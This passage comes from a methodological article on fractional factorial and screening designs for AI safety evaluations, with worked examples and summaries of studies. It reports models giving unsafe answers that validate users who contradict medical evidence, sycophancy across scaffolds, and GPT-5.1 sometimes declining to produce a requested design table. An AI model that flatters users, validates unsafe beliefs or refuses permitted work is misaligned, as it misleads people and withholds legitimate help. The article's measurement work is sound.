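Zhou and Gilmour also prove that if a two-level design repeats no configuration, its total word count depends only on the numbers of factors and configurations. The theorem also covers designs with partial aliasing, where two effects share a column only in part and a word can count as a fraction. A better design therefore moves aliasing to longer words but cannot remove it. With seven factors in 16 configurations, the office agent's design has seven four-letter words. Lin and Stufken's example also has seven words, two of three letters, three of four and two of five. Its interactions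 are less aliased with one another, but some of its main effects are no longer clear.

### A screen of four agent add-ons

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, the study of an agent that sets up a geoscience simulator, is a clear example of a regular fraction applied to a language agent. The agent was a DeepSeek model running in Claude Code, and its four add-ons were:

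| Factor | Setting when on |
|---|---|
| R: Retrieval | Search by meaning through the simulator's documentation and examples |
| S: Stop hook | Automatic check of the files whenever the agent tries to finish, with errors sent back for repair |
| X: Validator | The same check, as a tool the agent may call while drafting |
| M: Memory | A 775-token cheat sheet in the system prompt |

The design sets M = RSX, so it includes every combination with an even number of add-ons. Each of the eight configurations attempted 17 validation tasks three times. The score measures how closely the agent's files match a reference.

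| Add-ons on | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.910 |
| R and S | 0.857 |
| R and X | 0.893 |
| R and M | 0.885 |
| S and X | 0.917 |
| S and M | 0.919 |
| X and M | 0.921 |
| All four | 0.885 |

Retrieval had a main effect of −0.037, and all four configurations with it scored lower than all four without it. The other main effects were +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for memory and −0.008 for the stop hook. The spread between the three repeats implies a standard error of about 0.009 for each effect, so only retrieval's effect is clearly different from zero.

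Since the defining relation is I = RSXM, the six two-factor interactions fall into three aliased pairs: RS with XM, RX with SM, and RM with SX. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives the same pattern for an industrial experiment on how temperature and three concentrations affect a product's stability. In the simulator study, the estimate for the RS and XM column, based on average scores, is −0.010. This is about as large as the validator's main effect and just as uncertain, and the eight configurations cannot show which of the two interactions it reflects.

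The stop hook and the validator both ran the same checking program, xmllint, so with the hook on, the agent's files were checked whether or not it had the validator. Switching on the validator therefore changes less when the hook is already on, and the paper notes that the validator's main effect partly mixes the two. Their main effects are not aliased, because the columns for S and X are balanced against each other. An evaluator would expect the overlap to show up as an interaction between S and X, but that interaction shares its column with the RM interaction. The estimate for that column was only +0.002, which could mean that both interactions are negligible or that they cancel out.

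The study also added a ninth configuration, with the stop hook, validator and memory on, as the best combination predicted by the main effects. On the validation tasks, however, the hook's main effect was slightly negative, so the main effects favour the validator and memory alone, a pair already in the fraction. The added configuration scored 0.911 and that pair scored 0.921, a difference within the noise with three repeats each. Testing a predicted best combination is still worthwhile because it checks whether the main effects add up as assumed. Here they predicted about 0.923 for the added configuration, compared with the observed 0.911.

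The differences were larger on ten harder tasks held back for the final evaluation. The bare agent averaged 0.720, the agent with the stop hook and validator 0.781, and the agent with the validator and memory 0.768. Only these three of the eight configurations were tested on the harder tasks, so the main effects on those tasks can't be estimated.

The same fraction produced a clearer result on OpenFOAM, a fluid dynamics simulator, where the hook checked for missing files. Each configuration attempted 30 tasks once. The four with the hook scored between 0.835 and 0.870, and the four without it scored between 0.681 and 0.697. The hook's main effect was +0.168, and no other main effect exceeded 0.007 in magnitude. When one factor is this dominant, the aliasing between pairs of interactions hardly matters.

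A third test, on the molecular simulator LAMMPS, used six configurations that did not form a balanced fraction. Memory was on in all of them except the bare agent. For the DeepSeek model, the paper reports that memory had the largest effect, +2.13 on a ten-point scale. Because this is the average score of the five configurations with add-ons minus the bare agent's score, it measures the effect of having any of these sets of add-ons against having none. Retrieval's reported effect of +1.55 also depends partly on the bare agent, and falls to about 1.1 when the bare agent is excluded.

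### Designs written by language models

An evaluator may be tempted to ask a chatbot for the table of signs. Vazquez, Rother and Charles-Gonzalez (2025), in *A systematic assessment of Large Language Models for constructing two-level fractional factorial designs*, tested this with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then the default models in ChatGPT and Gemini. They set 36 tasks, with 4 to 26 factors in 8, 16 or 32 configurations, and ran each one ten times per model. The prompt asked for the design with the highest resolution and minimum aberration, and for the finished table only. For smaller designs the models often succeeded:

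| Task | Optimal designs from GPT-5.1, out of 10 | Optimal designs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 factors in 8 configurations | 5 | 10 |
| 7 factors in 8 configurations | 10 | 10 |
| 7 factors in 16 configurations | 8 | 9 |
| 8 factors in 16 configurations | 8 | 8 |
| 6 factors in 32 configurations | 6 | 10 |
| 7 factors in 32 configurations | 1 | 2 |
| 8 factors in 32 configurations | 1 | 1 |

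Vazquez and colleagues conclude that the models can effectively construct optimal designs with up to eight factors. This holds fairly well for designs with 8 and 16 configurations. With 32 configurations and seven or eight factors, however, the models succeeded at most twice in ten attempts. On larger tasks, they often produced tables with missing entries, and GPT-5.1 sometimes declined to give a design. Newer models may do better.

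A seriously flawed table could also look much like a correct one. For seven factors in 16 configurations, each model's worst table had a resolution of 1, meaning that at least one factor was on in more or fewer than half of the configurations. For designs with more factors, Vazquez and colleagues recommend textbooks or statistical software, such as the R package FrF2.

Whatever its source, a short script can check a design. For seven factors in 16 configurations:

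1. Confirm that the table has 16 different rows and no missing entries.
2. Add up each column, with + as +1 and − as −1. Every total should be zero.
3. Multiply each of the 21 pairs of columns row by row and add up the products. Zeros mean that no two main effects are aliased.
4. Do the same for the 35 sets of three columns. Zeros mean that the design has at least resolution IV.
5. Do the same for the 35 sets of four. A total of 16 or −16 identifies a word, and there should be seven.

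A total of −16 means the word has a minus sign, as with D = −AB. Any total other than 0, 16 or −16 indicates partial aliasing, which regular fractions don't have.

The last step is needed even when the design is optimal, because equally good designs can have different aliases. Vazquez and colleagues' example for seven factors in 16 configurations uses F = ABD, whereas the office agent's design uses F = BCD. Both designs have seven four-letter words, but AB shares its column with CE and DF in their example and with CE and FG in the office agent's design. An evaluator who took the signs from one design and the alias list from the other would consider the wrong explanations for an interaction.

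## Plackett-Burman designs and designs for constrained factors

The size of a regular fraction is always a power of two, so an evaluator who can build more than eight configurations but fewer than 16 can use only eight. Plackett-Burman designs fill such gaps because their sizes are multiples of four. A design with 12 configurations can test up to 11 factors, and one with 20 can test up to 19. Lin and Draper point out in *Generating alias relationships for two-level Plackett and Burman designs* that a Plackett-Burman design whose size is a power of two is a regular fraction, so the new sizes are 12, 20, 24, 28 and so on.

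### Building the 12-configuration design

The whole design follows from one row of 11 signs, which Minitab's *What is a Plackett-Burman design?* lists along with those for larger designs:

+ + − + + + − − − + −

To get the second row, the evaluator moves every sign one place to the right and brings the last sign round to the front. Repeating this gives 11 rows, and a final row of minuses completes the design. The office agent has seven factors, so it needs only the first seven columns:

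| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | 20% |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | 4% |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | 4% |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | 4% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | 4% |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | 4% |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | 4% |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | 20% |
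| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | 20% |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | 4% |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | 4% |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 4% |

Each column has six plus signs and six minus signs, and any two columns contain each of the four sign pairs three times, so no two main effects are aliased. Minitab writes the same sequence down the first column instead of along the first row. The resulting table is equally balanced but has some different signs, so evaluators should work out the aliases from the table they use.

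### One interaction spread over many factors

The goal and the shell are on together in configurations 1, 8 and 9. The logging notice, F, is on in two of these three and off in the third. The average failure rate is therefore 9.3% with the notice and 6.7% without it, and the notice appears to add 2.7 points although it does nothing. C, D, E and G are each on in only one of the three, so each appears to lower the rate by 2.7 points. The estimates for A and B are correct. With no sampling noise, the designs for the office agent compare as follows:

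| Factor | True main effect | 8-configuration fraction | 12-configuration Plackett-Burman | 16-configuration fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Goal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B: Shell | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C: Retrieved text | 0 | 0 | −2.7 | 0 |
| D: Memory | 0 | 8 | −2.7 | 0 |
| E: Context | 0 | 0 | −2.7 | 0 |
| F: Logging | 0 | 0 | +2.7 | 0 |
| G: Reasoning budget | 0 | 0 | −2.7 | 0 |

The 2.7 points are a third of the 8-point interaction between A and B. The column for that interaction matches the F column in eight rows and differs in four, and (8 − 4)/12 = 1/3. For C, D, E and G the counts are reversed, which gives −1/3. This partial overlap between columns is called *partial aliasing*. In the 12-configuration design, every two-factor interaction adds plus or minus one third of its value to the estimated main effect of every other factor, but does not affect the estimates for its own two factors.

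These false effects are smaller than the 8 points that the eight-configuration fraction assigns to memory, but there are more of them. With the usual 1,280 samples, the standard error of each estimate is still about 1.5 points. A false effect of 2.7 points has a little over a 40% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level, so about two of the five inactive factors would appear significant. An evaluator who ranks the factors by size would still usually put A and B at the top.

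Each of the office agent's main effects can pick up a third of each of 15 interactions, and these leaks add up. In the ten-factor polymer hardness example in JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, the number of interactions is 36. If all 15 interactions were 2 points in size with random signs, together they would typically shift a main effect by about 2.6 points. If their contributions all had the same sign, the shift would be 10 points.

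Xu and colleagues' *Nonregular fractional factorial designs* lists three consequences of ignoring interactions in these designs: missing a real effect, finding a false one, and getting an effect's sign wrong. A wrong sign could be the worst of these in a safety evaluation. If memory raised the office agent's failure rate by 1 point, its estimated effect would be 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 points, so memory would appear to lower the failure rate.

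For seven factors, the 16-configuration fraction needs four more configurations but avoids these problems, so it is usually the better choice. The Plackett-Burman design compares more favorably for nine to 11 factors, because a regular fraction of 16 configurations then reaches only resolution III, and resolution IV requires 32.

### Projection onto a few factors

If only three factors turn out to matter, the evaluator can ignore the other columns and treat the design as an experiment on those three. Any three columns of the 12-configuration design contain all eight combinations of signs, four of them once and four twice. The evaluator therefore has a full factorial in the three factors, with half of it repeated, and can estimate all their interactions. In the eight-configuration fraction, by contrast, the columns for A, B and D contain only four of the eight combinations.

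Twelve configurations cannot include all 16 combinations of four active factors. The design can still estimate the four main effects and all six two-factor interactions if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Five active factors have 15 main effects and two-factor interactions in total, which is more than 12 configurations can estimate separately.

Projection works only if the evaluator picks the right factors, and the leaks described above make that harder.

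### Recovering the interaction

The complex aliasing in Plackett-Burman designs can help identify interactions, although for decades statisticians regarded it as a defect and used the designs only for main effects. Hamada and Wu showed how to do this in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing* (1992). A partly aliased interaction affects many estimates, so an analyst can look for the interaction that would produce the observed pattern. Their method relies on effect sparsity and on *effect heredity*, the assumption that an interaction matters only if at least one of its factors has a main effect. The analyst fits the main effects, tries adding interactions that involve the apparently active factors, removes terms that are no longer needed, and repeats these steps until the model stops changing.

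In the office agent's results, A and B stand out, so their interaction is an obvious term to add to the model. Adding it at 8 points brings the estimates for C to G to zero, so one term replaces five. The four columns not assigned to any of the seven factors provide a further check. Without interactions, their comparisons would differ from zero only by chance, but all four are plus or minus 2.7 points, which the interaction also explains.

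Memory and this interaction are completely aliased in the eight-configuration fraction, and *A New Analysis Strategy for Designs With Complex Aliasing* (2020) explains that separating such effects requires additional configurations.

Partial aliasing still reduces precision. If the analyst keeps all seven main effects in the model, five-ninths of the variation in the interaction's column overlaps with the columns for C to G. The interaction's standard error rises by half, from about 1.5 to 2.3 points, but that is still small enough to detect an 8-point effect. If all 11 columns are in use, the overlap is complete, and the analyst has to drop some factors before estimating any interaction.

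The method can also fail in ways that more samples would not fix. Suppose the agent fails 12% of the time when the settings of A and B agree and 4% when they differ. Neither factor has a main effect, but their interaction is 8 points. The estimated main effects are zero for A and B and plus or minus 2.7 points for the five factors that do nothing, so a search that follows heredity would look for interactions among the wrong factors.

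A failure that needs three conditions is even harder to identify. If the agent fails 20% of the time only with A, B and C all on, configuration 9 is the only one with the higher rate. Each estimate compares the configurations where a factor is on with those where it is off, so this one configuration makes all seven estimates 2.7 points in size. They are positive for A, B, C and G, and negative for D, E and F. The estimates therefore can't distinguish the three real causes from G, the reasoning budget. The 16-configuration fraction does better because it implicates only one inactive factor, long context.

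JMP advises users to assume that only main effects matter when they analyse a Plackett-Burman design. That assumption is too restrictive for safety work, but an interaction inferred from 12 configurations is best treated as a guess to test in new configurations.

### Three levels, or more factors than configurations

*Definitive screening designs* give each factor three levels, so they can detect a curved response. According to *Constructing Large Orthogonal Minimally Aliased Response Surface Designs* (Vazquez, Goos and Schoen, 2025), a design for m factors needs at least 2m + 1 configurations when m is even and 2m + 3 when m is odd. Seven factors therefore need 17 configurations. The main effects, measured as straight-line trends, are not aliased with each other, with any two-factor interaction or with any curvature. The interactions and curvatures are partly aliased with one another.

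These designs suit numerical settings, such as a reasoning budget of 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, or a context length, which also has a natural middle. A shell is either installed or not, so it has no middle level, but the 17-configuration design requires every factor to be set to its middle level three times. Researchers have developed related designs that mix three-level and two-level factors. For an agent with only on/off factors, there is no curve to estimate, and the 16-configuration fraction is the simpler choice.

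*Supersaturated designs* have more factors than their configurations can separate, such as 20 factors in 12 configurations. Twelve configurations allow only 11 independent comparisons, so some of the 20 main effects must be at least partly aliased with each other. The designs keep these overlaps small on average, and the analysis depends on very few factors being active. They make sense when each configuration is very expensive. An evaluator who can build 24 configurations can instead use a Plackett-Burman design, which keeps all 20 main effects separate from each other.

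### Designs chosen by computer

Ready-made tables do not fit every set of factors. Suppose the evaluator merges memory and the instruction to consult it into one three-level factor. With the office agent's six other factors, this gives 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible configurations. The evaluator can use a program to select the best subset of a given size from this list for estimating the chosen effects.

The usual criterion is *D-optimality*. The program searches for the set of configurations that maximizes the determinant of XᵀX, where the matrix X has one row for each chosen configuration and one column for each term in the statistical model. A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the estimates. For two on/off factors and four configurations, testing every combination once gives a determinant of 64, while testing the baseline twice and each factor once on its own gives 32.

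There are usually too many subsets to compare them all, so the program starts from a random one and repeatedly swaps one of its configurations for a better one from the list. It stops when no single swap helps. The resulting design may not be the best possible, so it is sensible to try several random starts. To exclude forbidden combinations, the evaluator only has to leave them off the list.

A design needs at least as many runs as there are terms to estimate. A factor with *L* levels needs *L* − 1 terms, and an interaction needs the product of its two factors' terms. The modified office agent has nine terms with main effects only: one for the overall average, six for the on/off factors and two for memory. Adding all the two-factor interactions brings the total to 36. The design is optimal only for the terms the evaluator lists, and an omitted interaction can distort the estimates of the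 listed terms.

### A large design with missing configurations

Two language model studies from 2026 show how designs of this kind work in practice, although neither measured harmful behaviour. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* examined systems that search a collection of documents and answer questions from what they find. It varied eight stages of such a system:

| Stage | What it does | Options |
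|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns text into numbers for searching | 4 |
| Chunking | Splits documents into passages | 4 |
| Enrichment | Adds summaries or context to passages | 4 |
| Retrieval | Finds candidate passages | 3 |
| Query augmentation | Rewrites, expands or splits the question | 5 |
| Reranking | Reorders the passages found | 4 |
| Compression | Shortens the text passed to the model | 2 |
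| Agentic gate | Checks the evidence or the draft answer | 4 |

The researchers estimated that testing all 30,720 combinations would cost more than $600,000 in model fees. They instead used a D-optimal design of 242 configurations, ten more than the number of terms in their statistical model. The 232 terms were the average, 22 terms for main effects and 209 for the 28 two-factor interactions.

The researchers ran only 167 configurations. Twelve others hit time or query limits, and the researchers dropped another 63 that used GraphRAG, an enrichment method based on a graph of the entities in the documents. In a separate test of four configurations, GraphRAG had not improved the search results. That test varied one factor at a time, the practice the researchers had set out to question, and it did not measure whether GraphRAG made the answers more faithful to the documents.

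Without GraphRAG, the model still has 212 terms, so 167 configurations cannot estimate all of them at once. Answer faithfulness, the outcome of the main test, was available for only 122 configurations. Agents often time out, so an evaluator planning a similar screen of them would need a much wider margin of configurations over terms.

The main hypothesis was that the 28 interactions would explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness left after main effects. The researchers fixed this hypothesis before collecting data and stored a digital fingerprint of the plan, but did not register the plan with a third party. A later reanalysis used the 113 configurations whose detailed records survived. The interactions explained 4.0% of the remaining variation when each of the 4,820 answers was treated as a separate observation. They explained 42.8% when the answers were averaged by configuration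 and question set, which gave 339 averages.

The researchers accepted neither figure as a test of the hypothesis, which they reported as not confirmed. They withdrew the first figure because answers from the same configuration are not independent. The second is inflated because the analysis fitted 92 interaction terms to only 339 averages. Even if none of those terms had a real effect, they would be expected to explain about 29% of the remaining variation by chance, which is above the 20% threshold.

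The interaction between query augmentation and the agentic gate stood out. Analysed separately, it explained 20% of the remaining variation, with a p-value below one in a billion. But the configurations had all answered the same questions, some harder than others. When the researchers accounted for this, using data from 57 configurations, the p-value rose to 0.37.

They then tested all 20 combinations of the two stages, with three repeats and 43 questions instead of the planned 200. One of the five query methods differed from those in the original design. The interaction between the stages was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but explained only 3.3% of the remaining variation. On a 100-point scale, splitting a question into parts scored 4.7 points above the additive prediction with one gate and 5.0 points below it with no gate. These details are less certain than the overall test because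 the paper gives two different ranges for the 20 average scores, 0.37 and 0.20.

Search quality showed stronger signs of interaction. Adding the three largest gains from single changes predicted a 47% improvement, but a system that combined those changes improved by 17%. That system also differed from the baseline in other ways, so the shortfall cannot be attributed solely to interactions among the three changes. In the main design, the choice of embedding interacted with both enrichment and reranking, and both interactions remained significant after a correction for testing many pairs.

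### Prompts with exactly three components

Some constraints limit how many factors can be on at once. An agent platform might let operators connect only three of 15 tools, for example. Standard fractions and Plackett-Burman designs don't fit this rule because their configurations turn on different numbers of factors. *TCARD*, by Xie and colleagues, constructs designs in which every configuration turns on the same number of factors. The method is meant to include each factor equally often and each pair of factors equally often.

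They tested it on prompts for grade-school maths problems. Each prompt contained exactly three of 15 optional instructions, such as "Think through this step by step." This allows 455 prompts, and each design used 21 of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 problems with every prompt.

Because adding one instruction requires removing another, each main effect compares an instruction with the alternatives rather than with an empty prompt. The 21 prompts include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs of instructions, so the interactions within at least 42 pairs cannot be estimated.

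Xie and colleagues compared nine designs, including three versions of their own tuned by simulation for three, four or five active instructions. They analysed each design's results in two ways and counted the instructions that both analyses selected. They then put the three instructions with the highest estimates into one prompt and compared its accuracy on new problems with that of a prompt containing none of the 15 instructions. The baseline accuracy was about 83%.

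| Design | Instructions picked out by both analyses | Change in accuracy with the top three, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for three active | 3 | Zero or below |
| Tuned for four active | 4 | +1.1 (1.3) |
| Tuned for five active | 0 | +1.8 (1.6) |
| Same method, untuned | 1 | −0.4 |
| Simple balancing rule | 0 | −2.1 |
| Random | 1 | +1.1 (1.3) |

The paper's text credits each tuned design with three or four instructions, but its table gives none for the version tuned for five. That version still had the largest gain on new problems, and the random design did as well as the version tuned for four, but none of the gains is clearly different from zero. Xie and colleagues argue that the random design succeeded by luck, since its uneven estimates would have given a user little reason to trust its ranking. The same argument applies to the version tuned for five.

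The comparison also favoured the tuned designs, because the tuning used a pilot of 800 extra answers, about a fifth of the 4,200 in each main experiment. Estimating 15 effects from 21 prompts leaves only six degrees of freedom for judging the noise, fewer than the ten the paper states.

Large harmful effects were much easier to find. Telling the model to set up equations or to organise the information in a table lowered its accuracy, and both instructions ranked among the worst three in nearly every design. For eight of the nine designs, a prompt made from the three worst instructions lowered accuracy on new problems by 4 to 7 points. The random design's worst three lowered it by 6.7 points.

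## What full factorial safety studies show about interactions

The choice between resolution III, IV and V depends on how large the interactions are, which full factorial experiments can measure.

### The same rates on two scales

Two factors can interact on one scale and not on another. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and each of two factors triples the odds of failure. The odds are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing, here 1 to 99. With one factor, the odds are 3 to 99, a failure rate of 2.9%. With both, they are 9 to 99, or 8.3%.

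| | Second factor off | Second factor on |
|---|---|---|
| First factor off | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| First factor on | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Adding the two separate increases to the baseline predicts only 4.9%, so the factors interact when effects are measured in percentage points. The interaction is 1.7 points, and each main effect is 3.7 points. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, which logistic regression uses), each factor adds the same amount whether the other is on or off, so the interaction is zero.

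If these two factors were the office agent's goal and shell, the eight-configuration fraction would show a false effect of 1.7 percentage points for memory, while an analysis in log-odds would show none. But an operator who wants to know how many extra incidents to expect needs percentage points. Log-odds are also awkward for rare failures, because a configuration with no failures among its samples has no finite log-odds.

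Some interactions remain on every scale. The office agent's shell raises the failure rate with the strongly worded goal but has no effect without it, and no rescaling can make those two effects equal. The same is true when a factor raises the failure rate in one condition and lowers it in another.

### Cancer questions from users who contradict the evidence

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models about 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 unproven alternatives. They crossed treatment type with the user's attitude to the treatment and with whether five questions were sent in one conversation or separately. GPT-5-mini graded each set of five answers. Of 1,680 planned sets, 1,272 were complete.

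The researchers expected more unsafe answers when the user contradicts the medical evidence, either by favouring an alternative treatment or by doubting a standard one. That hypothesis is an interaction between treatment type and attitude. The rates of unsafe answers were:

| | User favours the treatment | User doubts the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative treatment | 15.4% (50 of 324) | 1.6% (5 of 319) |
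| Standard treatment | 8.7% (27 of 309) | 13.4% (43 of 320) |

The interaction between attitude and treatment type is 9.3 points, larger than the main effect of either attitude (4.6 points) or treatment type (2.6 points), so these factors do not follow the hierarchy principle.

The paper also gives the rates by format:

| | Five separate questions | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the evidence | 21.2% (66 of 312) | 8.1% (27 of 332) |
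| User agrees with the evidence | 8.2% (25 of 305) | 2.2% (7 of 323) |

Using one conversation lowers the unsafe rate by 13 points when the user contradicts the evidence and by 6 points when the user agrees with it. But it divides the odds by 3.0 in the first case and by 4.0 in the second. The format therefore seems to matter more for users who contradict the evidence if its effect is measured in points, and slightly less if it is measured in odds. Kouzy and colleagues tested for an interaction in odds and found none that was significant (p = 0.57). Comparing the same four rates in points gives p = 0.03, if the conversations are treated as independent. An evaluator who chose the scale after seeing the results could report either conclusion, so the analysis plan should specify the scale beforehand.

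The format effect has more than one possible cause. In one of the five questions, the user thanks the model for its advice and says they will follow it. When this question is sent on its own, it refers to an exchange that never happened, and Kouzy and colleagues suggest that this may have made the separate questions harder to answer safely. The judge is another weak point. Its grade matched the human annotators' overall grade in 73% of 88 pilot conversations, but only two of those conversations had the lowest grade, which defines an unsafe answer.

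### What half of the cancer design would have shown

Kouzy and colleagues ran all eight combinations of treatment type, attitude and format; the following reanalysis is not theirs. A half-fraction would have used four of those combinations, with format set by the product of the signs for treatment type and attitude. The main effect of format would then be aliased with the interaction between treatment type and attitude, which the researchers were looking for.

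There are two such halves. In one, all users who contradict the evidence send separate questions (21.2%) and all users who agree with it have one conversation (2.2%), so format appears to have an effect of 19.0 points. In the other, the pairing is reversed. The figures are 8.2% for separate questions and 8.1% for one conversation, so format appears to have almost no effect.

| Design | Estimated increase from sending separate questions |
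|---|---|
| Full factorial | 9.5 points |
| Half with contradicting users sending separate questions | 19.0 points |
| Half with agreeing users sending separate questions | 0.1 points |

In this table of rates, contradicting the evidence also adds 9.5 points (the earlier 9.3 differs because the groups are unequal in size). One half-fraction estimates the sum of the two effects, and the other estimates their difference. The standard error of each estimate is a little over 2 points if conversations are independent, so neither mistake is due to chance. An evaluator with the second half would probably drop format from further testing and never learn that contradicting the evidence matters. The paper does not list each of the eight rates, so its tables do not show what an evaluator would have concluded from either half about treatment type or attitude.

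A different choice of factors would have protected the evaluator from this error. Suppose the design used "user contradicts the evidence" as a factor in place of attitude. The eight conditions would be the same, but the 9.5-point effect would now be a main effect, and the weaker 4.6-point effect of attitude would be an interaction. A half-fraction would then alias format with that weaker interaction and estimate the format effect at about 14 or 5 points, depending on which half was run. Both estimates are inaccurate but have the right sign. An evaluator who suspects a specific interaction can make it a factor in this way without adding any conditions.

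### A small average effect of scaffolding

A scaffold is the software that turns a model's separate responses into a working system. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared direct access to a model with three scaffolds:

| Set-up | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model with the whole question |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools |
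| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy may then revise |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers |

The study crossed these four set-ups with six models and four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The latest version of the paper, dated 1 October 2026, keeps 60,112 scored evaluations of the 62,808 collected. Gringras excluded the sycophancy answers for Gemini 3 Pro because a different Gemini model had produced them, which leaves data for 92 of the 96 combinations.

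The average share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct access, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Scaffold choice explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, and benchmark choice explained 15.1%.

Scaffolds can matter even though they explain only 0.5% of the variance. When each outcome is either safe or unsafe, even an important factor explains little of the variance, because most of it is between individual answers given under the same conditions. The office agent's strongly worded goal triples the average failure rate from 4% to 12%, yet it would explain only about 2% of the variance. In the scaffolding study, a drop of 7.3 points in one of the four set-ups is enough to explain roughly 0.4%. The benchmark explains a larger share partly because each benchmark defines safe answers differently. With direct access, the models averaged 83.5% on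 truthfulness and 33.8% on sycophancy.

The scaffold's share also leaves out its interactions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with it and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. In a two-level design with only those two models, map-reduce would have a main effect of 1 point and an interaction with the model of 17.8 points, half the 35.6-point difference between the two changes. If a fraction aliased that interaction with another factor's main effect, that factor would appear to change sycophancy by about 18 points.

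Averaging over all the benchmarks still leaves large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers with direct access | Change with ReAct, in points | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
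| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gringras found overwhelming evidence that scaffold interacts with both model and benchmark. The interaction between scaffold and model remained when he left out Opus, which the testing software might have favoured because he had used Opus to build most of it.

The multi-agent scaffold is an even clearer case of a misleading average. Its overall effect was −0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct access. But accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. It rose from 96.8% to 98.6% where the passage did not, and the correct response was to say so. Truthfulness scores rose by 4.1 points.

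### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, but map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of which began with a question that showed options. Signs of the options appeared in none of the 150 prompts for the first part, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The final call received the whole question again and had to match the partial answers to the options.

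Switching on map-reduce therefore changed both the number of calls and the question each call contained. To separate these changes, Gringras ran a version that added the options to every part, using 200 questions on bias and truthfulness:

| Model | Safe with direct access, out of 200 | Safe with map-reduce | Safe with map-reduce and options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
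| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options removed most of the loss for Opus and none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

The missing answer options do not easily explain the opposite changes in sycophancy. In a separate experiment, Gringras put the same questions to five models with and without options. Without them, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 42.1% to 75.0% for Opus and from 15.0% to 29.3% for Llama 4. A judge model scored the open-ended answers, so part of the rise may be due to scoring. But if map-reduce had only made each question open-ended, Opus should have become less sycophantic, and it became more sycophantic.

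This experiment also crossed the question format with a scaffold that gave the whole question to three calls and combined their answers in a fourth. The totals for safe or correct answers show almost no interaction:

| | Direct access | Three full answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 of 1,100 | 772 of 1,100 |
| Open-ended | 843 of 1,100 | 837 of 1,100 |

Extra calls had little effect on the total when each call contained the whole question. To learn which property of a scaffold matters, an evaluator can therefore vary the number of calls and the content of each call as separate factors.

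### Interactions that differ between models

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) measured programming ability, not safety, but it directly compared the size of interactions across models. The study crossed three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and tested all 27 combinations on 164 Python problems. It then compared the success rate under three simultaneous constraints with the rate predicted by adding each constraint's separate effect.

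| Model | Average gap between actual and predicted success, in points | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |

The largest gap between predicted and actual success came when GPT-4o-mini had to answer a moderately urgent request in JSON, as an expert programmer. The separate effects predicted 85.4% success, but the actual rate was 73.2%. Adding the effects in log-odds rather than percentage points also predicts about 85%, so the choice of scale does not explain the gap.

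The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it looks because all eight predictions use the same baseline. Each prediction adds three single-constraint rates and subtracts the baseline twice, so if chance made the baseline 3 points too low, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high. Jadhav and colleagues call the gap a three-way interaction, but it also includes any two-factor interactions.

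Even so, a design that assumes no interactions would probably work better on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o-mini, but an evaluator cannot tell in advance which of the two the model being tested will resemble.

### One experiment, two outcomes

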